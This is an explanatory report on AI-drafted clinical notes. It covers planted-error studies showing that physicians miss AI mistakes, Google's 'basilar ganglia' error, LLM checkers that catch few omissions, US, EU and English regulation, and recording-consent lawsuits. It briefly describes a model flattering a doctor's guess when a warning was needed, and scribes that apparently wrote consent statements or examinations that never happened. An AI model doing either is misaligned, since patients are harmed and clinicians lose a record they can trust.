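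### Experiments with planted errors

The best way to measure review is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many survive. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

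- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of four faulty drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the problem in the draft about a child with ketoacidosis.

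Nevertheless, 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. A hospital that only asks its doctors whether they are happy with the tool could easily miss the problem.

The experiment was small, and the patients were fictional. The physicians may have been less careful than with real patients, although interruptions can also distract physicians answering real messages. Reviewing a message also differs from reviewing a note. The physicians had the patient's question in front of them, so they could have spotted the missing advice by rereading the question. A doctor reviewing a note was at the visit, unlike Biro's physicians, but usually has only their memory to check the note against.

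A study of mammograms shows that clinicians can miss errors even when the evidence is on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
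|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see every image themselves. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures measure trust in a supposed AI product, not the performance of a real one.

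*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

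Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for physicians given error-free recommendations and 76.1% for those given some flawed ones. If those averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three where both received sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 29 points.

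Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so (NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*). Their training clearly didn't fully protect them from the model's errors, but they had all received it, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

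*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients that found little sign that physicians trusted a chatbot too much. Researchers checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, and a computer program could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed any.

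In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers often failed to act on sound advice. One explanation is that advice has no effect unless a busy clinician acts on it. With a draft, the same inaction leaves any mistakes in place.

Clinicians do correct a good deal, however. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined edits to AI drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and only 7.2% of the changes concerned language style. They were clearly reading for content at least some of the time, but a study of edits can't show which errors they missed.

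### The "basilar ganglia" mistake

One of Google's papers contains an error that many expert readers missed. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduced medical imaging models from the Med-Gemini family, a successor to Med-PaLM 2. One of its examples was a head scan report in which the model identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an area of dead tissue left by a past stroke.

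The basilar ganglia do not exist. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. The Verge reports that nobody at Google caught the mistake in the paper or in the blog post announcing the models. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed it and told the company.

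Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, and its staff told Moore that "basilar" was a typo. After he publicly criticised the unannounced edit, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) now states in a caption that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report is unchanged.

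The caption is more convincing than the claim of a typo because it acknowledges that the model wrote the word, and a model could well reproduce a slip that is common in the reports it was trained on. But Google gave no figure for how often the slip appears in the training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo.

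Google is probably also right that most specialists would understand the phrase, because "ganglia" points to the intended structure. But a hurried reader might think of the basilar artery, where a stroke typically needs very different treatment.

Neither explanation accounts for why the error went unnoticed, and Google didn't directly answer The Verge's question about that. The example was meant to show the model finding an abnormality that the original radiologist had missed, so readers may have focused on whether the finding was real and paid little attention to its name. This is only one anecdote, and the authors weren't treating a patient, but it shows that adding expert readers doesn't guarantee that one of them will spot a plausible wrong word.

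### How many serious errors could reach the record?

A simple formula connects the error rate of the drafts to the risk that remains after review:

Serious errors filed = drafts × share with a serious error × share missed

HCA's doctors write about 200,000 notes a month with its platform. At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues found potentially serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) from another scribe product. At that rate, about 10,700 of HCA's drafts would need an important correction each month, but this is only an illustration because the error rate comes from a different product.

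No study has measured how many of those corrections doctors would fail to make, so the table tries three values.

| Share of faulty drafts missed | Filed with a serious error each month | About one note in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 530 | 370 |
| 20% (assumed) | 2,100 | 94 |
| 66.6% (Biro's physicians, with messages) | 7,100 | 28 |

None of these rows estimates HCA's real error rate. Its platform may make fewer serious errors than the UC Davis scribe did in 2024, and HCA also checks the drafts in other ways. Most of the errors might never hurt anyone, for instance because a nurse questions a wrong dose or nobody relies on that part of the note again.

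On the other hand, any serious errors that the UC Davis physicians overlooked would add to the total.

By the same formula, a better model might not make the record much safer. If a new version halves the share of drafts with a serious error, but doctors come to trust it more and miss 40% of the faulty drafts instead of 20%, the number of errors filed stays the same. Biro and colleagues suspected an effect of this kind, since most of their drafts were sound and the physicians may have become less vigilant as a result.

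An error that reviewers miss can also spread. Shah described a case at Providence in which a person accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the mistake.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI-written content to older hospital records. When this content included possible diagnoses that the record didn't support, language models carried some of them into new summaries. The usual automated quality scores didn't reflect the change. Because the added content was synthetic, the study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. A doctor who reads such a summary may still have little reason to suspect the original note.

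### Do review aids help?

Suppliers and hospitals have tried several ways to make errors easier to find. The evidence for most of them is thin.

Some products let the doctor compare a statement in the draft with the part of the transcript or record it came from. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that Amazon's HealthScribe links its notes to the transcript, but presents no test of whether the links help clinicians find errors. They probably do, because people defer less when checking is easy. But the doctor has to open the link, and may take its presence as proof that the statement is correct. Facts missing from the draft have no link to check.

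Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking the source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving clinicians the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. This makes sense for a language model, which can write a fluent explanation even when its answer is wrong.

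Providence has added warnings on doubtful passages, which Shah calls "confabulation alerts", to its systems. The Verge gives no figures for how well they work. These warnings can help a doctor with limited time focus on the riskiest sentences, but the doctor may then read everything else less carefully. The warnings also have to be attached to a sentence, so on their own they can't mark an omission.

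Using a second model as a checker is the aid with the best data. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also audited three commercial scribes, tested such checkers in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They started with accurate notes from 112 consultations and made 495 faulty copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or changed something in the other 202. Models then scored each note against the transcript.

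Eight versions of an ordinary checker rated the faulty copy worse than the accurate note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or change, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Asking the checker to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, improved the results for omissions only slightly. This is probably because the model can compare a false statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to examine.

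The researchers got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The model answers a series of specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?", instead of the broad question "Is anything missing?"

One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 180 of 1,000 drafts had an omission, the rate at UC Davis, the more sensitive version would catch about 66, miss 114 and wrongly flag 51 accurate drafts. Both versions had difficulty detecting an omission when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the assessment mentioned.

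Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest, since their company runs such checks. Their thresholds also didn't carry over to notes from real scribes, so a hospital would have to adjust the checker to its own scribe product. Even so, the less sensitive version has an important advantage for the doctor because it shows the missing fact, which is much easier to recognise than to recall unprompted.

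A checker could still make doctors complacent. Suppose it flagged 37% of the drafts with serious errors and doctors corrected all of those. In the illustration with a 20% miss rate, the number of faulty drafts filed each month would fall from about 2,100 to 1,300. But if doctors then missed 32% of the faulty drafts that the checker hadn't flagged, the benefit would disappear.

Leung and colleagues warn that scribes may add to "note bloat", the growth of long and repetitive notes. A shorter draft takes less time to check, and its errors are easier to find, but a scribe that shortens its notes may also leave out something important. A safer way to reduce the checking is to take unnecessary work away from the model, as the Taiwanese hospitals did when they had their software copy vital signs directly.

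### Would doctors do better on their own?

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write notes without AI, which is the strongest reply to these concerns. Topaz and colleagues cite a home care study in which about half of the problems that nurses and patients discussed were missing from the record. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, since some of the problems were minor or outside the nurse's role.

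*MEDEC* (2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding an error, and 40% of those reporting an error considered it serious. Some of these reports may be mistaken, though patients can also notice errors that nobody else would.

Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, and a good short note may leave out much of what people said. But an AI draft would also do badly by that standard, so applying it only to AI drafts would be unfair.

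Some errors missed in review have had serious consequences. Topaz and colleagues describe a dictated report in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another case, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery in the wrong place. Older speech-recognition software made those errors, but hospitals now rely on the same kind of review to catch errors in AI drafts.

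None of this shows that AI drafts are as safe as notes written without AI. The Suki and Veterans studies can't establish this either way because they tested unedited drafts and had clinicians work from recordings instead of writing up patients they had just seen.

A fair comparison would use the final, signed notes from real visits. Researchers would record every visit and randomly assign some to an AI draft that the clinician reviews as usual and others to the clinician's usual method of writing notes. Reviewers who didn't know how each note was written would check it against the recording and, where possible, the examination findings. They would count hallucinations, omissions and misattributions, and rate how serious each one was.

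In the earlier illustration, about 1.1% of signed notes would still have a serious error with a 20% miss rate, and about 3.6% with the miss rate for messages. It is unknown whether either rate is worse than the rate in notes doctors write on their own, because nobody seems to have measured both on the same scale.

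## What do Google's terms and the law allow, and who answers for a mistake?

MedLM's terms let hospitals use it to draft documents but not to diagnose or treat patients, and they made the customer responsible for checking what it wrote. US law similarly may regulate software as a medical device if it recommends a treatment, but mostly doesn't if it only drafts notes. If an error in a signed note harms a patient, the clinician and the hospital will probably be held responsible before the supplier is, but courts have decided very little about AI drafts.

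### MedLM's terms

Google barred customers from using MedLM for clinical purposes, for medical advice, or in any way that needed approval from a medical device regulator. Patients could not use it directly. According to Google Cloud's model card, professionals could ask it medical questions only for education, meaning medical training or reinforcing what they had already learned. Customers could use it without restriction for scheduling, other administrative work and non-clinical research.

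The card also lists four examples of forbidden uses:

- searching records for patients who may be addicted to opioids
- detecting a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerting staff
- suggesting follow-up or treatment from a patient's record and latest mammogram report
- ranking depression treatments for a particular patient.

But the same document recommends MedLM for drafting after-visit summaries and history-and-physical notes. Augmedix built MedLM into a scribe for emergency departments.

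These terms are consistent if writing is separate from deciding. The doctor examines the patient and decides what is wrong. The model then turns existing text into a shorter or tidier document, which the doctor corrects and approves. In each of the four forbidden uses, the model would add a judgement that no clinician had made. Three of the four match, almost word for word, examples of regulated software in current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Google presumably copied them from an earlier version, so it seems to have set its limits where device law starts to apply.

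Writing and deciding are harder to separate in practice. A model that summarises a long record has to leave things out, and omitting any mention of an old blood clot can change the treatment as much as bad advice would. A patient may also follow an after-visit summary exactly as written. The education rule is also hard to enforce, because the software cannot distinguish a doctor who asks about a drug interaction during a shift from one who is revising for an exam.

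Another objection is that Google's terms moved most of the responsibility to the customer. Hospitals had to train their staff, test whether the model was safe for their own use, and guard against inaccurate, missing or biased content. Google also advised them to check how well the model worked for different groups of patients and to repeat the full evaluation whenever they changed a prompt.

The hospital should do some of this work, because it knows its own patients and prompts. But only Google knew what was in the training data and could change the model, and few hospitals could test a tool as thoroughly as HCA did. Google recommended MedLM for summaries, so it would have been fairer for Google to publish how accurate those summaries were.

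### Senator Warner's questions

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 8 August 2023, four months before MedLM went on sale. Warner (2023) said that a hospital in his state belonged to the Mayo Clinic's care network. He noted that Google's own research had found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in Med-PaLM 2's answers than in physicians'. He also quoted a senior Google researcher who had worked on the model and told the *Wall Street Journal* that they would not yet want such technology in their own family's care.

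The first of his 12 questions was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. A doctor who types "this is just a migraine, isn't it?" might get agreement when she needs a warning about a possible brain haemorrhage. The second was about memorisation. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, which could reveal patients' private information if that text came from their records.

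In response, a Google spokesperson told The Hill (*Senator warns Google over AI use in hospitals*) that only a select group of organisations had the model, for limited testing, and that these organisations kept control over their data. Google doesn't seem to have published a reply to the individual questions, but the documents it later released with MedLM answer some of them.

| What Warner asked | What MedLM's documents say |
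|---|---|
| Had Google tested for sycophancy? | Nothing |
| Had it tested for memorised patient data? | The private training data was de-identified, but there are no test results |
| What documentation did hospitals receive? | A model card, which refers to the 2023 preprint for evaluations |
| How often would Google retrain the model? | Google would "refresh" the models, with no schedule |
| Did Google train models on hospitals' patient data? | No |
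| Would patients know about the model, and could they opt out? | Nothing |
| Which hospitals had it? | No list |
| What would prevent over-reliance? | A professional must review every draft |

The last answer is weak because relying too much on the model makes people review its output badly. The silence about patients' choice also mattered because it left each hospital to decide whether to tell patients anything.

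### When is software a medical device?

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a tracing of the heart.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
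4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected text on 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The head of the FDA presented the revision as a way to promote AI, but the text mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might use.

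The main change is that the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics had complained that the 2022 guidance went further than the statute.

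The fourth condition matters most for language models. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also include a warning to the clinician about any missing or unexpected information. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician has no time to review the reasons for the output and automation bias gets worse under pressure.

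A draft note that records what the doctor and patient said is the easiest case. The guidance includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among its examples of unregulated functions, and the statute separately excludes much administrative and record-keeping software. A scribe processes sound to get the words, but it doesn't treat the sound itself as evidence of disease. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that diagnoses bronchitis from recordings of people coughing or reciting sentences. A scribe that did this, or that added a diagnosis the doctor had never mentioned, would need a different legal analysis.

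The FDA doubts that a hurried clinician can properly review a recommendation, but because of the exemption, it doesn't ask whether that clinician can properly review a note, even in an emergency department. A note that wrongly lists an allergy can cause harm as quickly as a bad recommendation.

**A general medical answer.** A doctor might ask MedLM which drugs interact with warfarin. Software that gives professionals reference information about a drug or disease can stay outside device law if its sources are sound and the professional can review them. MedLM gave no medical sources, so the doctor could have checked the answer only against her own knowledge. Google's education rule avoided this problem formally, but not necessarily in practice. A system that cites the guideline it used has a stronger case for staying outside device law.

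The same answer has a different legal status if it goes to a patient, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the FDA's other digital health policies apply to software for patients and caregivers. Under some of those policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk products, so a patient chatbot can meet the legal definition of a device without going through FDA review.

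When a program suggests treatments for one patient, whether the FDA considers it a device depends largely on what the doctor can see. Two of the FDA's examples are programs that compare a patient's record with a database of clinical studies and rank the possible treatments. The one for cancer drugs provides the full study reports, points out which studies best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug. The FDA doesn't consider it a device. The one for depression provides none of this, so the FDA considers it a device.

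The woman who reacted badly to nivolumab had two weeks until her next dose. A tool that advised her doctor to cancel that dose could avoid device regulation if it showed the guideline, the grade of her reaction and anything missing from the record. If the tool told staff what to do during the reaction, it would almost certainly be a device.

The new policy on single recommendations is riskier for a case like hers, because somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and a model can be wrong about that too. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended another dose partly on the grounds that she had no alternatives.

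### What must hospitals and patients be told?

The US government also certifies health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tool.

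Both requirements will end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the change in October. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), but it still drops the AI requirements.

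ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the information. Some replied that its real readers were the staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That is a good reply, because a nurse on shift was never likely to study how a sepsis alert had been validated. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small one may lack the bargaining power to get them.

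The effect on AI scribes may be limited, since a program that only drafts notes may never have counted as a predictive tool. The effect on sepsis alerts and risk scores is greater.

A Medicare pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests, Nonalgorithmic reports. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

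Some states require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. California's AB 3030 has done so since January 2025. If generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, and so is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

The second exemption makes sense if reviewers catch errors, but the physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the planted ones. Under AB 3030, a patient could receive a faulty message like those with no sign that a model wrote it. Still, the law gives hospitals a reason to have someone review every message, and disclosure alone would not have corrected the advice.

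Since January 2026, Texas has gone further by requiring healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with a service or treatment, with no similar exemption for reviewed text.

### The European Union and England

European law, much like US law, starts from the maker's stated purpose. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a medical device, but software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually is, and an outside body must normally assess it. If a scribe records only what people said, its maker can reasonably argue that it is just documentation, though that argument weakens as the maker adds suggested diagnoses or treatment plans.

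The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for AI that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment. Makers of these "high-risk" systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. The act also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These requirements are more demanding than MedLM's terms, which required a review but did little to ensure its quality.

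These duties don't apply yet. The act originally set August 2027 as the date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A scribe that is not a medical device might not be subject to most of them anyway.

NHS England took a stricter view of scribes in guidance published in April 2025. Under that guidance, a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. The supplier then has to register it with the UK regulator, in at least the lowest-risk class. Suppliers and NHS organisations must both carry out clinical safety assessments, and the organisations must also assess the risks to patients' data. In early 2026, NHS England added a national register of suppliers that certify their own compliance.

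So the same scribe could be regulated as a medical device in England but treated as ordinary office software in the United States. The English position seems closer to the evidence, because summarising a record involves leaving some of it out. But registration in the lowest class depends largely on the supplier's own declaration, and it did not prevent the wrong drug names and diagnoses that Healthwatch England found in NHS records.

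### Recording and consent

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital send patient information to a supplier if the two have signed a business associate agreement. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reports that this applies to suppliers such as Microsoft and Abridge. For MedLM, Google offered infrastructure that could support HIPAA compliance, but the customer had to configure its own systems properly and was responsible for the result.

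State law often determines whether a clinic may record a conversation, which HIPAA doesn't settle. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation generally has to agree to be recorded. If a patient brings his wife, the clinic should therefore ask her too.

Several patients have sued over recorded appointments, mostly in cases about Abridge. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, over the recording of an appointment that July. He says he discovered the recording when he read his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation (ArcaMax). If a court counted every recorded visit as a violation, the damages for 10,000 visits would be $50 million.

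De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports an allegation that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. According to a May 2026 review of AI lawsuits by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), these statements were in the notes that the tool generated. If so, they could be standard template wording, or the model could have added them to fit the template, much as other scribes have recorded examinations that never happened. In either case, an AI-drafted note is poor evidence that the patient agreed to the use of AI. A hospital would be safer with a signed form or a separate entry by the clinician.

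In April 2026, patients filed a similar federal case against two other California groups, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, TechTarget reports. The patients rely on state privacy and medical confidentiality laws and the Federal Wiretap Act, according to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*.

In a newer suit, a parent whose two children were patients at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio claims that Abridge used recordings of patient conversations to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly ask parents for permission. The parent also claims not to have known that the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Ohio generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, so the claim about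 training may matter more than the claim about recording.

None of these suits seems to have produced a final judgment, but they suggest that it is risky to rely on a vague notice about "technology used in your care" for consent. A patient may accept a recording that helps the doctor write a note but refuse to let a company keep it to train a model.

Patients may also have trouble getting the recording. In one of the first rulings on the question, a judge in Washington state decided that a patient had no right to the audio. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* explains that the judge considered it administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. Other courts may disagree, but if they follow this ruling, a patient who thinks the note is wrong could have no way to prove what she said.

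### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, and the scribe leaves it out of the note. The doctor signs the note. A month later, a second doctor reads it and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

In the United States, the patient would probably start with a malpractice claim, and would have to show that a doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused her injury. The first doctor took responsibility for the note by signing it, so blaming the software is unlikely to help her much. She could argue that a careful doctor might also have missed the omission, and the experiments on review would give her some support. A court might reply that allergies are exactly what a doctor should check. The second doctor may share the blame if he didn't ask about allergies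 before prescribing.

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors rather than employees. The hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it bought the scribe without testing it, ignored reports that the scribe left out allergies, or scheduled so many patients that nobody had time to read the drafts. Separately, the federal discrimination rule requires the hospitals it covers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from the decision tools they use.

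A claim against the scribe's supplier is harder. The patient could argue that the product was defective, or that the supplier knew about the problem and gave no warning. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, which affects whether she would have to prove carelessness. The supplier would also point out that it told the hospital to have every draft reviewed. A claim against Google would have been harder still, because Google made the model inside another company's scribe and its terms made the customer responsible for safe use.

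The contract between the hospital and the supplier may determine who finally pays. It can cap the supplier's liability or require one side to cover the other's losses. The patient has no say in these terms and usually can't see them.

The evidence may be missing too. In the Hawaii pilot, the supplier deleted recordings after 30 days, so by the time of the reaction nobody could have checked whether she had mentioned the allergy. Keeping the audio longer would help settle such disputes, sometimes in the doctor's favour, but it would leave more private conversations for someone to steal or misuse.

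European patients may soon find it easier to claim compensation. A new EU directive on defective products expressly includes software and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can sometimes presume the defect, the causal link or both. A supplier could still argue that a scribe that clearly requires review is not defective just because one draft was wrong.

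A good reason to hold the clinician responsible is that she was in the room and may be the only person who can tell that the note is wrong. If the supplier carried all the risk, she would have less reason to check. But she can correct only her own notes, while the supplier can change the prompt that causes the same omission in thousands of notes. It would be sensible for clinicians to answer for errors that a careful reading would catch, and for suppliers to answer for recurring errors that they knew about or would have found with reasonable testing. Hospitals can partly arrange this now by negotiating contracts that require the supplier to report known faults and pay for the harm they cause.

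## How should a hospital test and monitor such a system?

A hospital should first test the system on cases where it knows what the draft ought to contain, then try it with a small group of clinicians and count the serious errors. The pilot has to include a fairly large number of drafts, because even 100 without a serious error are compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 3%. After launch, the hospital should keep checking signed notes and repeat the tests when the model changes. Most US hospitals now use AI to draft notes, but nobody seems to have published how many test it on their own patients.

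### The main US guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, universities and technology companies. The guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. It is voluntary and general, and does not specify sample sizes or maximum error rates.

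In May 2026, CHAI released more detailed governance playbooks, with examples and templates, which more than 100 healthcare organisations had helped to develop (CHAI, 2026). The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers a hospital's safeguards and training but not individual AI products, so a certified hospital could still have an inaccurate scribe.

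For note drafting, the most useful document is CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, which lists measures and suggested limits for ambient scribes. It came out in July 2026 with a playbook of 42 recommended practices. Suki and Nabla, which both make scribes, were among the organisations leading the working group (CHAI, 2026). Both companies know the products well but would benefit from lenient limits.

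### Before the pilot

The first step is to write down what the system may and may not do. A hospital might allow a scribe to draft notes of adult clinic visits in English, but forbid it to suggest diagnoses that the doctor didn't mention. Without such a list, the emergency department may start using a scribe that the hospital tested on routine check-ups, even though the test results don't apply there.

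The hospital also has to decide how risky the task is, and current guidance may rate the risk of scribes too low. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, but only periodic ones for documentation tools. One scale in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) rates a tool as low risk if an expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it. But a missing allergy can change a patient's treatment, and the physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the planted errors. A hospital would be safer treating a scribe as a tool that informs clinical decisions.

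The second step is to test the system on simulated cases. The MedStar test is a practical model, as 11 scripts were enough for Biro to show that the two products made significantly different kinds of errors. A hospital can write its own scripts around known weak points. For example, in an invented telephone visit:

- The patient says that penicillin gives her a rash.
- Her husband mentions that he takes warfarin.
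- The doctor suggests ibuprofen, then changes her mind and recommends paracetamol.
- Nobody examines the patient.

A correct draft records the allergy and the paracetamol. It doesn't list warfarin among the patient's medicines or ibuprofen as the treatment, and it contains no examination findings. The testers should write down these requirements before they see any drafts, because a fluent draft can make a missing fact seem unimportant. They should also run each script several times, with different speakers and background noise, since the output varies.

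If the hospital skips this step, doctors in the pilot can check the drafts only against their memory and will probably miss many omissions. Simulated cases can't predict the error rate in real visits, though. In *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, Wang, Yang and colleagues combine simulation with human ratings, automated scores and evaluation by language models. The automated methods are inexpensive enough to repeat often, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them to find omissions, which they often miss.

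### A silent test and a small pilot

CHAI recommends a silent evaluation before the pilot. The system drafts notes from real visits, but clinicians don't see the drafts and write their own notes as usual. Reviewers can then compare both sets of notes with the recording. Patients still have to agree to be recorded, but an error in a draft can't reach their records.

The silent test also measures how often the hospital's clinicians make mistakes without AI. The hospital will need that figure to judge whether the scribe has made its records better or worse. But clinicians get no help with their notes during the test, so it will probably have to be short.

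In the pilot, a small group of clinicians starts using the drafts. UC Davis asked 31 physicians to each rate ten drafts on each of two days, which was meant to cover most of their notes from those days. This is better than letting doctors choose which drafts to rate, because they might mainly remember the very good and very bad ones.

Taylor and colleagues report that the survey took a median of 38 seconds per note. At that speed, 300 surveys take just over three hours, or about six minutes for each of 31 doctors. But the 38 seconds don't include reading the draft. If checking a draft against the recording takes ten minutes, 300 drafts would take 50 hours. A reasonable compromise is for doctors to rate all the drafts and for someone else to check a random 50 or so against the recordings. This would also show how many errors the doctors overlook.

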